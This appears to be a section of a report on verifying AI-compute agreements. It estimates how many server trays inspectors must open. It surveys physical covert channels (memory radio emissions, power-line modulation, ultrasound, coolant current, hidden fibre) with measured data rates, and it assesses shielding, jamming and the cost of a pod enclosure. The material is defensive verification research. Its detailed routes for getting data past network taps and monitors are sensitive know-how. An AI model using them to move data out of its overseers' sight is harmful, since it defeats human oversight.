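*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework by Brundage and colleagues. The framework's highest level of assurance combines short-notice inspections, destructive testing of samples and continuous monitoring for deception, which they consider "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

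### How many machines to open

Since nobody can open every server, inspectors have to choose at random, and the formula for random challenges to a tap's records applies to trays as well. If a fraction *p* of the trays contains a forbidden device, *n* independent choices all turn up clean trays with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which leaves

detection probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the trays are bad, inspecting 100 gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, inspecting 300 gives 95 per cent, and inspecting 3,000 makes it practically certain. If only 0.1 per cent are bad, the chances are 10, 26 and 95 per cent. A 95 per cent chance takes about 3/*p* inspections, where *p* is the fraction of trays that are bad.

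This formula assumes, as MIRI states, that every check finds a flaw if there is one. That is reasonable for random challenges to hashed records, because a computer compares two strings, but an inspector may miss an implant that an intelligence service designed to escape notice. Let *r* be the recognition rate, the chance that an inspector who examines a bad tray realises it is bad. Each inspection then exposes a violation with probability *pr*, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*.

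| Share of trays that are bad | Recognition rate | 100 inspected | 300 inspected | 3,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 39% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 14% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

A recognition rate of 10 per cent means inspecting ten times as many trays as perfect recognition would require for the same confidence. Glancing at 3,000 trays is therefore as good as tearing down 300 if a teardown is ten times as likely to recognise the device. Tearing down 300 trays would destroy about $67 million of hardware, assuming each of a rack's 18 trays accounts for an equal share of MIRI's rack price.

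Even the corrected formula overstates the chance of detection, because it treats each failure to recognise a device as independent. If an operator installs a hundred copies of one implant, a given method is more likely to miss all of them or none. The operator can also practise on a replica first. If the verifier thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agreed X-ray procedure can show the implant at all, scanning more trays can't raise the chance of detection above 50 per cent. At that point, adding a different method helps more than adding trays, and a few teardowns at a laboratory that isn't announced in advance may be enough to make the operator doubt its rehearsals. MIRI gives no measured recognition rate for any of its levels, and a trial in which one team hides devices and another looks for them would be an obvious way to get one.

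Inspecting a sample of trays also works better against violations that require modifying many of them. On a site with 25,000 trays, an operator would have to modify at least 0.7 per cent of them to put a hidden link in each of its 174 pods, and 300 perfect inspections would have an 88 per cent chance of finding a modified tray. An operator that only wanted to get answers out of a single pod would need just one modified tray, which 3,000 perfect inspections would miss 88 per cent of the time.

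An undeclared drive in a front bay is even harder to catch by sampling, because somebody can pull it out while the inspectors are walking down the aisle. The sample is reliable only if nobody touches the racks between the inspectors' announcement of their choice and their arrival, and the cameras have to confirm that nobody did.

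## Which physical signals can carry data past a network tap, and how fast?

An operator can get data out without a courier if its machines can signal to a receiver outside the monitored area. A working computer gives off radio waves, sound and heat, and the current it draws varies with its workload. Software can deliberately vary all of these to send data, and a network tap doesn't record any of them.

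Most published demonstrations come from research on data theft. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) describes the usual attack in three stages: malicious software gets into an isolated network, collects data, and sends it out. An AI operator can start at the last stage. It still needs a receiver within range, but it can put one behind a wall or under the floor of its own building.

Some physical signals require only software on unmodified machines, so an inspector who opens the server will find nothing unusual. Most of the faster ones require a purpose-built transmitter, which an inspector has some chance of finding.

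### The limit on any signal

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a signal can carry data reliably through noise:

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the range of frequencies the signal can use, and it limits how many separate pulses fit into a second. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. It limits how many pulse strengths the receiver can tell apart, and the logarithm converts that number into bits. Engineers often give the ratio in decibels, where each increase of 10 decibels multiplies it by ten. This simple form assumes that signal and noise are spread evenly over the band.

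A slow signal carries data slowly, however strong the operator makes it. If a server needs about 100 seconds to warm up and cool down once, its heat signal has a bandwidth of roughly 0.01 hertz. If that signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, log₂(1,001) is about 10, and the capacity is 0.1 bits per second. Making the signal another thousand times stronger only raises the capacity to 0.2 bits per second. A radio signal 25 megahertz wide has a capacity of 25 megabits per second even when it is no stronger than the noise around it.

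This capacity is a calculated upper limit, and real equipment falls short of it, often by a long way.

### Radio and light

A computer's memory runs on a clock that ticks hundreds of millions of times a second, and it gives off faint radio waves at that frequency. Heavy memory use changes the pattern of these waves, so a program can send data by varying its memory use. *BitJabber*, a 2020 conference paper by Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, demonstrated this on two Dell desktops with a program that had no special privileges. The receiver was an antenna and an inexpensive software-defined radio. With the antenna close to the computer, the program sent 300 kilobits per second with an error rate below 1 per cent. With the antenna in the next office, behind 15 centimetres of concrete, it sent 100 kilobits per second with an error rate below 0.5 per cent.

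Distance mattered more than the wall, which made little difference. In 2022 the same researchers published an extended version, *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel*, with tests on a newer desktop in a case of metal and plastic. They received 1 kilobit per second from 6 metres away, the farthest their room allowed. They could not pick up a usable signal from the metal-cased Dells beyond 4 metres, although replacing one metal panel with glass restored the signal. Their summary table lists 300 kilobits per second beside a distance of 6 metres, but those figures come from separate tests.

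The table also covers about twenty other channels. The one with the longest range used radio emissions to send 14 bits per second over 250 metres, far enough to reach a car park. Another flickered a hard drive's indicator light to send 4 kilobits per second to a light sensor up to 20 metres away with a clear view of it. These results can be hard to reproduce. When Zhan and colleagues rebuilt GSMem, an earlier radio channel, its error rate at 1 kilobit per second ranged from zero to 4.7 per cent, depending on the computer, compared with less than 0.1 per cent in the original paper.

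An AI rack may give off a weaker signal. All three computers tested were desktops. Zhan and colleagues write that servers radiate just as strongly, but they did not test one. They expect weaker signals from devices with low-power memory, which Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 servers use for their main processors. The accelerators' own memory sits inside the chip package, which may also weaken the signal. Other programs using the memory at the same time probably cause errors.

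Yu, Fu and colleagues object that earlier tests of memory emissions assumed ideal radio conditions and stationary equipment. Their objection about radio conditions applies to a crowded data hall, but the one about stationary equipment hardly does, because an operator can bolt its receiver to the wall and spend weeks finding the best position.

A hidden radio transmitter would be much faster than any of these. An ordinary Wi-Fi module sends hundreds of megabits per second across a room, and the NSA's USB implant shows that a radio can fit inside a plug.

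### Power lines

A busy processor draws more current than an idle one. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) used a program to switch processor cores between full load and idle thousands of times a second. They read the resulting signal with a current sensor clamped around the computer's power cable without touching the wire. A laptop's audio socket was enough to record the sensor's output.

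The 1,000 bits per second usually quoted from *PowerHammer* was measured on a desktop. The server in the same experiment sent 100 bits per second without errors, or 200 with about 1 per cent of bits wrong. At 500, about a quarter were wrong. Guri and colleagues then moved the sensor to the building's main electrical panel, where other appliances add noise. There the desktop could send only 3 bits per second without errors, or 10 with about 4 per cent wrong.

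An AI rack draws over 100 kilowatts, while that server had two 750-watt power supplies, so the rack's signal could be far stronger. But dozens of similar racks on the same supply would also produce far more noise. In its *side-channel attack* coverage of July 2026, The Hacker News reported that three researchers at Zhejiang University say a cloud customer with ordinary access to GPUs can swing a data centre's power draw fast enough to threaten the local grid. Their attack, Bit2Watt, is meant to cause disruption, not to send data, but it suggests that software on accelerators has a good deal of control over the current.

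Even the server's 100 bits per second would be enough to send a ten-page research result in 20 minutes.

With added hardware, the rate is much higher. Household power-line adapters already carry network traffic over mains wiring, and MIRI treats several megabits per second as a lower bound for a hidden modem.

*SPECTER* (2026) presents a more recent channel, in which software signals by switching the power that a USB port supplies to an attached device. The message isn't in the USB data, so a monitor that reads only USB traffic would miss it. But reception failed with some combinations of computer and device, and the switching can set off visible notifications or interrupt the device. Removing the USB ports stops this channel as well as the use of USB drives.

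### Sound in air

The fastest sound links use ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. *Indoor airborne ultrasonic wireless communication using OFDM methods* (Jiang and Wright, 2017) reports sending 180 kilobits per second over 6 metres, and 45 kilobits per second over 11 metres, with a commercial transducer. A transducer converts voltage into sound and back, and this type was first designed for autofocus cameras. A laboratory-made transducer that works at higher frequencies sent 800 kilobits per second over 0.7 metres.

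The test conditions favoured the sender. The researchers aligned the transducers with a laser, gave them a clear line of sight, and worked in a room with no detectable ultrasonic noise. They found no errors at these rates, but their signal generator could store only 90 milliseconds of signal, so the 6-metre test sent only about 16,000 bits. A longer test might have found a few errors. In a data centre, server fans would add noise, and a rack full of cables leaves few clear lines of sight. MIRI also points out that an ultrasonic transducer has no legitimate purpose in an AI server and is hard to hide because it must be exposed to the air to work.

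Software alone sends data much more slowly. Zhan and colleagues list one channel that sent 50 bits per second over 5 metres by making a computer's power supply emit sound, and another that sent a quarter of a bit per second over 8 metres by changing the speed of a fan. A pair of computers with speakers and microphones reached 230 bits per second over 11 metres, but data-centre servers rarely have either.

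### Sound in metal and coolant

Ultrasound travels through metal far better than through air. Lawry, Wilt and colleagues (2013), in *A high-performance ultrasonic system for the simultaneous transmission of data and power*, fixed two ultrasonic transducers exactly in line on opposite sides of a metal wall. MIRI gives their data rate as 17.37 megabits per second through 63.5 millimetres of steel. The system also sends electric power through the wall, so a device on the far side wouldn't need its own battery.

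More transducers can carry more data. Ashdown, Liu and colleagues put seven closely spaced pairs on a steel plate 40 millimetres thick (*High-Rate Ultrasonic Through-Wall Communications Using MIMO-OFDM*, 2018). When they used methods to reduce interference between the pairs, the theoretical capacity rose in proportion to the number of pairs.

Two racks that touch or stand on the same floor could in principle exchange data this way, though the path would be less favourable than a clean steel plate. MIRI notes that the single-link tests it cites all used coupling gel on clean, flat surfaces. In one of those tests, from 2023, the link crossed two thin steel plates with 100 millimetres of fluid between them and carried 19.2 kilobits per second, about 1/900 of the rate through solid steel. None of these experiments sent a signal along a rack's frame, through its bolts or across a concrete floor.

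Cooling pipes connect many racks, and water carries sound well. MIRI cites a test that sent 4 megabits per second through layers of steel, water and steel. That signal crossed the water as if through the side of a pipe, but a smuggler would want to send it along the pipe from one rack to another. MIRI expects the capacity along a pipe to be far above hundreds of bits per second, but it found few strong case studies. Pumps, bends and valves would affect the capacity, and only a test on a real cooling loop could show how much.

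### Electric current through coolant

The water in a cooling loop also conducts electricity, though poorly. A hidden transmitter could apply a small varying voltage at one end, and a sensitive receiver could measure it at the other. MIRI gives a calculation for this method but cites no experiment.

The calculation assumes a column of treated water 2 metres long and 1 square centimetre across, with a resistance of about 20 megohms. The transmitter applies 10 millivolts. Thermal noise, the random voltage that any warm resistor produces, comes to about 200 microvolts, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 34 decibels, or about 2,500. The assumed bandwidth is 100 kilohertz. MIRI gives the result as about 1.5 megabits per second, but these inputs lead to a lower figure:

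C = 100,000 × log₂(1 + 2,512) ≈ 1.13 megabits per second

The slip has little effect on the argument, because MIRI relies on a more cautious "hundreds of kbps" in its main text. The assumed bandwidth matters more. It depends on stray capacitance, the unintended storage of charge between the water and nearby metal, which smooths out fast changes in voltage. A limit of 100 kilohertz at 20 megohms implies a capacitance of only 0.08 picofarads, but an ordinary oscilloscope probe adds about 10 picofarads. At 10 picofarads, the bandwidth falls to about 800 hertz and the data rate to roughly 15 kilobits per second. A better receiver or a higher voltage would raise the rate. The plausible range is therefore from around ten kilobits to a few megabits per second, and an inexpensive experiment with a coolant hose could narrow it.

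### Magnetic fields and heat

A Faraday cage, a closed metal box, stops radio waves but hardly weakens slowly changing magnetic fields. *ODINI* (2018), another paper from Guri's group, uses this by switching the processor's load at frequencies below 50 hertz. It calculates that metal walls up to 3 millimetres thick would weaken such a field by at most 5 decibels.

MIRI cites *ODINI* for 40 bits per second at 1.5 metres through a Faraday cage, but the paper's measurements don't support that combination. At 40 bits per second, a desktop's signal arrived without errors at 5 centimetres, but at 20 centimetres 20 to 30 per cent of the bits were wrong, depending on the computer. *ODINI* gives 1 bit per second as the effective rate at 1 metre, and even at that rate one of the three computers had 20 per cent errors. The 1.5-metre figure comes from a server, a stronger sender, which transmitted a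 21-bit test message over that distance at 5 bits per second. The paper's test with the cage was a separate one, in which a sensor 1 metre away picked up a steady tone from a desktop inside.

The range is so short because the field's strength falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the strength to an eighth. An AI rack draws much more current than a desktop and should produce a stronger field, but the low frequencies still limit the data rate. With a bandwidth of 200 hertz and a signal a million times as strong as the noise, the capacity is only about 4 kilobits per second. According to MIRI, purpose-built coils have sent 100 bits per second through a millimetre of aluminium. MIRI leaves magnetic signals out of its defences because they are so slow.

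Heat is slower still. Zhan and colleagues list a channel in which one computer sent 8 bits an hour by warming another computer 40 centimetres away. At that rate, a ten-page result would take about 20 months to send. A later version with a smartphone as the receiver reached 0.03 bits per second, which would cut the time to about six weeks.

### Stray optical fibre

An undeclared optical fibre could carry more data than all the other routes together. The operator could use standard data-centre equipment, which sends 200 or 400 gigabits per second over fibre. MIRI notes that a fibre is less than a millimetre thick and could be hidden in practically any solid object. It could run inside the jacket of a power cable or through a coolant hose. A verifier would have to find the fibre or the equipment at its ends, because a tap on another cable would not pick up its traffic.

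A fibre can also act as a microphone. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument sends light down a fibre and detects tiny changes in the reflections caused by vibrations straining the glass. A device hidden in the pod could send data by shaking the fibre, and the instrument could be kilometres away. MIRI reports a bandwidth of 50 kilohertz for one commercial instrument and infers a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 decibels from a test with a loudspeaker-like source 2 metres from the fibre. Those numbers give a capacity of about 0.4 megabits per second. Direct contact with the fibre would add about 30 decibels and raise the capacity to about 0.9 megabits per second, so reaching the megabits per second that MIRI expects would take better hardware. The operator could even use a permitted fibre, though a tapped fibre also allows data to be hidden in the light itself.

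### Tests on data-centre accelerators

Most of the experiments above used desktops or laboratory benches. *PowerHammer* and *ODINI* each included only one server, the same twelve-core IBM model. Researchers published measurements on data-centre accelerators in 2025 and 2026, but they were studying different questions.

Some studies measure what an accelerator leaks in normal use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200 and could distinguish training from other work by the current alone. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also uses measurements from an H200. This is good evidence that the current outside an accelerator follows the work inside it. Neither experiment involved sending a message, so they give no data rate. The server's power supply would also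 smooth the signal Kimpson measured before it reached the mains.

Other researchers did send messages, but only within a machine. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) reports 44 megabits per second between two programs sharing one Nvidia H100, with less than 1 per cent of the bits wrong. The rate has risen with each generation, from 20 megabits per second on the V100 to 27 on the A100 and 44 on the H100. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) sent over 70 kilobits per second between two GPUs through traffic on the link between them, with about 5 per cent errors. A hidden program could use such a channel to pass its results to a declared program, but the results would still have to get out of the building.

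There appears to be no published test in which software on a data-centre accelerator deliberately signals to a receiver outside the machine. The software-only rates for AI racks are therefore extrapolations, and they could be too high or too low. Metal racks and noise from neighbouring machines would reduce them, but an operator can make many machines send the same signal and can afford a far better receiver than the cheap equipment in these papers. The published record can also rise suddenly, as it did in 2020 when *BitJabber* raised it 75-fold from 4 kilobits per second. The H200 in both leakage studies came from the same company, Amodo Design, which has already fitted it with probes. Verifiers would learn more from a deliberate transmission test on that machine than from another desktop experiment.

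Only one software-only signal in the table, the radio emission from memory, exceeds the 5 kilobits per second in MIRI's example. Most of the purpose-built transmitters are at least 30 times as fast as that example. The rates are for a single sender unless the table says otherwise, and an eight-rack pod has 144 compute trays.

| Route | What the sender needs | Rate | Distance and conditions | Basis |
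|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory | Software | 300 kbit/s | Antenna close to a desktop | Measured by Zhan and colleagues |
| Radio from memory | Software | 100 kbit/s | Next room, through 15 cm of concrete | Measured by Zhan and colleagues |
| Radio from memory | Software | 1 kbit/s | 6 m from a desktop | Measured by Zhan and colleagues |
| Indicator light | Software | 4 kbit/s | 20 m, clear view | Listed by Zhan and colleagues |
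| Power line | Software | 1 kbit/s from a desktop, 100 bit/s from a server | Clamp on the computer's own cable | Measured by Guri and colleagues |
| Power line | Software | 10 bit/s | Main electrical panel, 4% errors | Measured by Guri and colleagues |
| Power line | Hidden modem | Several Mbit/s | Mains wiring | Estimate by MIRI |
| Sound in air | Software | 50 bit/s | 5 m, from a power supply | Listed by Zhan and colleagues |
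| Sound in air | Hidden transducer | 800 kbit/s | 0.7 m, laser-aligned | Measured by Jiang and Wright |
| Sound in air | Hidden transducer | 180 kbit/s | 6 m, laser-aligned | Measured by Jiang and Wright |
| Sound in metal | Hidden transducers | 17.37 Mbit/s | 63.5 mm of steel | Measured by Lawry and colleagues, rate from MIRI |
| Sound in coolant | Hidden transducers | 4 Mbit/s | Across layers of steel and water, not along a pipe | Test cited by MIRI |
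| Current through coolant | Hidden transmitter | 1.13 Mbit/s, possibly far less | 2 m of treated water | Calculated from the inputs of MIRI |
| Magnetic field | Software | 40 bit/s | 5 cm from a desktop | Measured in *ODINI* |
| Magnetic field | Software | 1 bit/s | 1 m, up to 20% errors | Measured in *ODINI* |
| Heat | Software | 8 bits an hour | 40 cm | Listed by Zhan and colleagues |
| Vibration of a fibre | Hidden vibrating device | 0.4 to 0.9 Mbit/s | Up to kilometres of fibre | Calculated from the inputs of MIRI |
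| Stray optical fibre | Hidden fibre and standard transceivers | 200 to 400 Gbit/s | Anywhere on the site | Ordinary commercial equipment |

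## Can these signals be blocked across a whole data centre?

A verifier can make a hidden signal useless without silencing it, either by weakening it on its way to the receiver or by drowning it in noise. MIRI puts both levers into the Shannon–Hartley formula:

C ≤ B × log₂(1 + P × a / J)

C is again the capacity and B the bandwidth. P is the power of the strongest signal the operator can send undetected, a is the fraction of that power that gets through the shielding, and J is the power of the verifier's jamming noise. Shielding lowers a, jamming raises J, and inspections and listening sensors lower P.

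Suppose the verifier wants to limit a radio band 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second. The capacity can then be at most a millionth of the bandwidth, so the signal-to-noise ratio can be at most 2^0.000001 − 1, which is about 0.0000007, or −62 decibels. The signal must therefore arrive at least 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. At such low ratios the capacity is proportional to the ratio, so every further 10 decibels of shielding or jamming cuts the data rate tenfold.

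The formula overstates the protection against an antenna in the corridor. It assumes that the shielding weakens the signal but not the jamming, which is true when the receiver is close to a jammer, for instance in a neighbouring pod with its own enclosure and jammer. But MIRI's design puts the jammer inside the enclosure with the sender, so the metal weakens the signal and the jamming equally before they reach the corridor. Reaching −62 decibels there by jamming alone would take 1.4 kilowatts of noise against a hidden 1-milliwatt transmitter. The verifier therefore depends more on sensors that detect the transmitter and on shielding that pushes its signal below the natural noise outside.

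### Why the openings matter more than the metal

A millimetre of solid steel is far more than enough to stop radio waves, but real shielded enclosures leak through seams, doors, vents and cable holes. MIRI calculates that at the memory frequencies used in *BitJabber*, each 7 micrometres of steel weakens the signal by about 9 decibels, so a millimetre would in theory weaken it by over 1,200 decibels. Because of the leaks, real enclosures weaken it by about 100 decibels.

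An AI pod needs many openings, since it takes in about a megawatt of electricity and must shed the same amount of heat. Builders of shielded rooms pass air and water through narrow metal tubes, which block radio waves longer than about twice the tube's width. Tubes 1.5 centimetres wide block frequencies up to roughly 10 gigahertz, and a vent can be a honeycomb of them. But some commercial radio chips work at 60 gigahertz, where the waves are only 5 millimetres long and would pass through. In MIRI's design, every cable, pipe and air duct therefore also makes at least two right-angle bends.

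The usual benchmark for shielded rooms is the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106, which the agency released after a freedom-of-information appeal. Testers concentrate on the weak points, measuring around the whole door frame, the air ducts, the filters and every joint they can reach. The lowest reading counts as the result for the entire enclosure. The shielding must also last five years without anyone retightening the bolts.

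Many secure rooms fall well short of this. US rooms for handling sensitive intelligence, known as SCIFs, follow a different document, Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in In Compliance Magazine, explains that ICD 705 doesn't specify how much radio signal the shielding must block. When shielding is required, it is usually foil inside the walls, and most pipes and cables pass through untreated.

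*SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* (In Compliance Magazine) compares measurements from two facilities. One followed NSA 94-106. The other had ICD 705 walls plus several upgrades, including shielded doors and power filters, but its shielding was at least 55 decibels worse on average, so it let through over 300,000 times as much power. The comparison is rough because the second facility had windows, its project required only 10 to 30 decibels of shielding, and the testers used different frequencies. But many of the faults the magazine lists come from ordinary building work, such as drywall screws through the foil and ceiling rods that pierce the shield hundreds of times. Contractors who retrofit thousands of pods in a hurry would probably make similar mistakes.

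How much shielding is needed depends on the sender. Sixty decibels of shielding weakens a signal as much as moving the receiver a thousand times further away in open air. The data rate of the memory emissions that Zhan and colleagues recorded had already fallen to 1 kilobit per second at 6 metres, so even a mediocre enclosure would make those emissions useless outside the pod.

A purpose-built transmitter is much harder to block. Suppose it sends 1 milliwatt across a 1-gigahertz band, the operator's antenna is a metre outside the enclosure, and the only noise is thermal. The theoretical capacity is then about 200 megabits per second through 60 decibels of shielding and about 23 kilobits per second through 100 decibels. Even an enclosure that met the NSA's specification would have to be supplemented with sensors or inspectors.

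### The gap in power filters

A power filter has to let through the mains current at 50 or 60 hertz and block the faster variations that could carry data. Engineers can't place the cut-off right above 60 hertz without losing a lot of power. Commercial filters for secure rooms are very effective at high frequencies, but according to MIRI they typically let through variations from above the mains frequency into the kilohertz range.

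With a gap of 10 kilohertz and a signal as strong as the noise, each cable can carry

10,000 × log₂(1 + 1) = 10 kilobits per second

With a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, the figure rises to about 66 kilobits per second. MIRI's example pod has 64 power cables, which together could carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second. That is at least a hundred times the few kilobits per second that MIRI would tolerate.

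NSA 94-106 is stricter, requiring 100 decibels of isolation on power lines from 1 kilohertz upwards. A filter that fully met it would narrow the gap to a tenth of its size, but at the same signal strengths, 64 cables could still carry between 64 and 430 kilobits per second.

MIRI would fill the gap with noise. A device on each cable injects a random signal below 10 kilohertz, and a sensor that receives a copy of this signal subtracts it and checks for anything else. MIRI expects this to reduce the capacity to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables together would carry 3.2 kilobits per second, which is just within the allowance.

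Blocking these signals across a whole data centre may be harder than it sounds. Limiting a 10-kilohertz gap to 50 bits per second requires noise with about 290 times the power of the signal, or 17 times its amplitude. If the operator can make the current in a cable rise and fall by 1 ampere, the device has to inject about 17 amperes of noise. The servers' power supplies smooth out fast changes, so software alone may vary the current by much less than an ampere, in which case less noise would be needed. However, the power draw of AI chips varies a great deal in normal work, so it may be hard to detect a deliberate signal with a sensor. An engineer with a current probe and one AI rack could measure how large a signal the verifier has to mask.

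### Breaks in pipes, floors and fibres

Sound and electric current travel best through unbroken material, so most of the remaining defences are gaps. In MIRI's design, the racks don't touch each other or the enclosure, and they stand on mounts that absorb vibration. Sheet metal reflects nearly all airborne ultrasound, and MIRI estimates that each right-angle bend in a duct reduces it by another 15 to 25 decibels.

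Cooling pipes need more work. Builders of secure rooms already use dielectric breaks, which are short pieces of non-conducting pipe that stop current in the metal. The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024) lists them among the standard measures, along with shielding foil, power filters and shielded doors. However, sound and current can still travel through the water inside the break.

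MIRI's solution is to let the water fall through open air into a transparent plastic tank inside the enclosure. The drop interrupts the sound, and anyone can see whether a cable or fibre runs through the water. An electrical connection between the tank's water and the enclosure wall drains off any signal in the water. But the water loses its pressure and picks up oxygen, so the cooling loop needs another pump and more protection against corrosion.

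MIRI also considers an operator who tunnels under the building and drills into a rack from below. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if a drill touched it.

Even on permitted optical fibres, the operator's equipment could add light that the tap does not register. To block it, the verifier can end each fibre at the boundary in its own device, which turns the incoming light into an electrical signal and uses that signal to drive a new laser. Extra colours and other odd features of the original light do not pass through. A pod that only answers requests needs a handful of these converters, at hundreds of dollars each. A pod that takes part in a larger training run would need hundreds of converters, because its fast links to other pods also cross the boundary.

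### Jamming and listening at the same time

A jammer that masks a hidden signal also masks it from the verifier's own sensors. The researcher Taneli Riihonen, quoted by the military communications association AFCEA, compares the problem to shouting at someone a hundred metres away while trying to hear another person whisper. A radio's own transmission can be 100 billion or more times as strong as the signal it is trying to receive. Military engineers call ways round this "look-through", and MIRI distinguishes two of them.

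In interrupted look-through, the jammer pauses at moments the operator cannot predict, and the sensor listens during the pauses. The method is well established; *Look Through Mode of Jamming System* (2009), a patent application, describes a jammer with a generator for such pauses. A hidden transmitter could be designed to stop transmitting whenever the jamming stops, but it would always react too late. If it is 3 metres from the sensor, the end of the jamming takes 10 nanoseconds to reach it, and the last of its own signal takes another 10 to travel back. The sensor therefore has at least 20 nanoseconds to detect the transmitter. With ultrasound, the same distance gives the sensor about 17 milliseconds, which ordinary electronics can use easily.

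This is harder for radio because echoes of the jamming inside a metal box may well last longer than 20 nanoseconds after the jammer stops. The operator's receiver can also pick up signals more easily during the pauses, so the verifier has to keep the pauses short and rare.

In continuous look-through, the jammer runs constantly and shares its random signal with the sensor, which subtracts it from whatever the antenna picks up. The more completely the sensor subtracts the jamming, the fainter the signals it can detect. MIRI cites a reduction of 39 decibels with commodity radios. If a transmitter could keep its signal just below the remaining jamming, and that signal left the enclosure together with the full jamming signal, a 1-gigahertz band could still carry about 180 kilobits per second.

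Marin, Turunen and colleagues got a better result in *Self-interference Cancelation Performance in Full-Duplex Jamming and Spectrum Monitoring*. They built a prototype for jamming drones, with a single antenna that sent noise and other jamming signals while listening for other users of the same band. Circuits in front of the receiver removed at least 40 decibels of the jamming at all but the lowest transmit powers, and software removed about 20 more. The total of about 60 decibels is close to the 62 in the example above. Two weak signals that the noise had completely hidden became visible.

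But their band was 80 megahertz wide, less than a tenth of the width in the example, and the cancellation was uneven even across that. With some types of jamming, raising the power left more residue, which hid weak signals again. The transmitters they detected were also ordinary ones, not designed to avoid detection. A verifier can improve on this by averaging over minutes or hours, as long as the residue stays steady. An operator can also do better by using a receiver with several antennas, which can compare what each one picks up and cancel part of the jamming without knowing the random signal.

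Jamming may also be illegal. US law, for example, generally forbids private parties to operate jammers, because they can block emergency calls and air traffic signals. MIRI suggests that the enclosure may help, since it keeps the noise in, but its study doesn't cover the legal questions. The parties to an agreement could write an exemption into their laws, but a regulator would still have to accept thousands of jammers running inside a sheet-metal enclosure that leaks at its openings.

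### An enclosure for eight racks, and what it costs

MIRI's example design protects one pod of eight Nvidia racks. A box of thin sheet metal with maintenance doors covers at least five of the pod's six sides, and more sheets separate the racks. Directional jammers inside the box point at individual racks. An antenna behind each jammer monitors signals from the pod, with a small metal plate between the antenna and the jammer. The power cables have filters and noise devices, the water passes through the tank, and the verifier's converters are on the frontend fibres. Inspectors can test the box by switching on a jammer inside and walking round the outside with a meter.

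MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 per pod. At $4 million per rack, a pod costs $32 million, so the protection adds roughly 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The raw steel costs only a few hundred dollars for 68 square metres. The range is wide mainly because of the power filters, which manufacturers now build largely by hand and to order. For the lower figure, MIRI added up the cost of a filter's components and doubled it to cover assembly and testing. It also assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide.

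The estimate is for parts only, and several of the things it leaves out cost more:

- Downtime. If the owner writes off a $32 million pod over five years, each day it stands still costs about $17,500. Two days of installation work would equal the low estimate for the parts, and nine days would exceed the high one.
- Guards. One guard post that is never empty takes more than four full-time people. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, that is over $400,000 a year.
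- Teardowns. Parts for all 174 pods of a site with 100,000 accelerators would come to between $6 million and $26 million, less than the $40 million for one teardown of ten racks.
- Training. Converters for all the fast links of a pod used for training could cost a few per cent of the servers, by MIRI's estimate. One per cent would be $320,000, more than twice the high estimate for the example pod.

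Even with all of this, the total cost would probably stay at a few per cent of the hardware's price unless inspectors destroyed racks often. Cankaya thinks operators and governments would accept a verification system that costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware's price, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The example design can meet the 10 per cent limit, but probably not the 1 per cent limit once staff and downtime are included.

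### A rack, a pod or a building

A boundary around every rack is the tightest choice, but the fast links between racks then cross the boundary, and each link needs a tap and probably a converter. If the boundary surrounds a pod instead, the fast traffic stays inside and only the frontend links cross it, so Cankaya recommends pods of a few hundred accelerators for monitoring inference.

Blocking these signals across a whole data centre may require the operator to change some things. Many sites use one pod to read prompts and another to write the answers, with a fast connection between them. MIRI thinks operators could usually fit both stages into one pod. For training, Cankaya sees a choice between a much larger boundary, possibly around the whole cluster, and taps that can handle the very fast links between pods.

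A boundary around the building has fewer openings for its size, and there is often already a fence and guards. But everything inside could work together unobserved, including staff, telephones and office equipment. Shielding a whole building to a high standard would also mean treating every pipe, duct and roof support, which is where the measured rooms leaked.

The best arrangement is probably a cheap metal box around each pod and a guarded outer boundary with radio sensors. The boxes keep pods from combining, and the verifier can search the corridor between them and the outer wall for an antenna. The outer boundary also matters because small leaks from many pods add up. MIRI's scheme has this nested form, but its example and cost estimate cover only the pod.

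### What secure-room practice suggests

Governments have worked on this problem for decades under the codename TEMPEST, which covers the study and control of stray signals that give away information. Much about TEMPEST remains classified, the Congressional Research Service notes, but the published part shows that shielding and filtering work and that they take time. In January 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence ordered all of the country's secure intelligence rooms to meet ICD 705, a directive dating from 2010, by the end of 2028, the Security Industry Association (2026) reports. That allows nearly four years to meet a directive that requires less radio shielding than would be needed to block a hidden transmitter.

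The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified settings, current data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on stray signals.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a second opinion on shielding AI hardware. This preliminary draft, to which security staff from several leading AI companies contributed, describes how an AI company could protect its models from the most capable intelligence services. It requires radio shielding and power conditioning for every room where the protected systems run, and bans wireless devices there. It also requires the machines that hold the most sensitive models to be in racks shielded to the NSA 94-106 specification.

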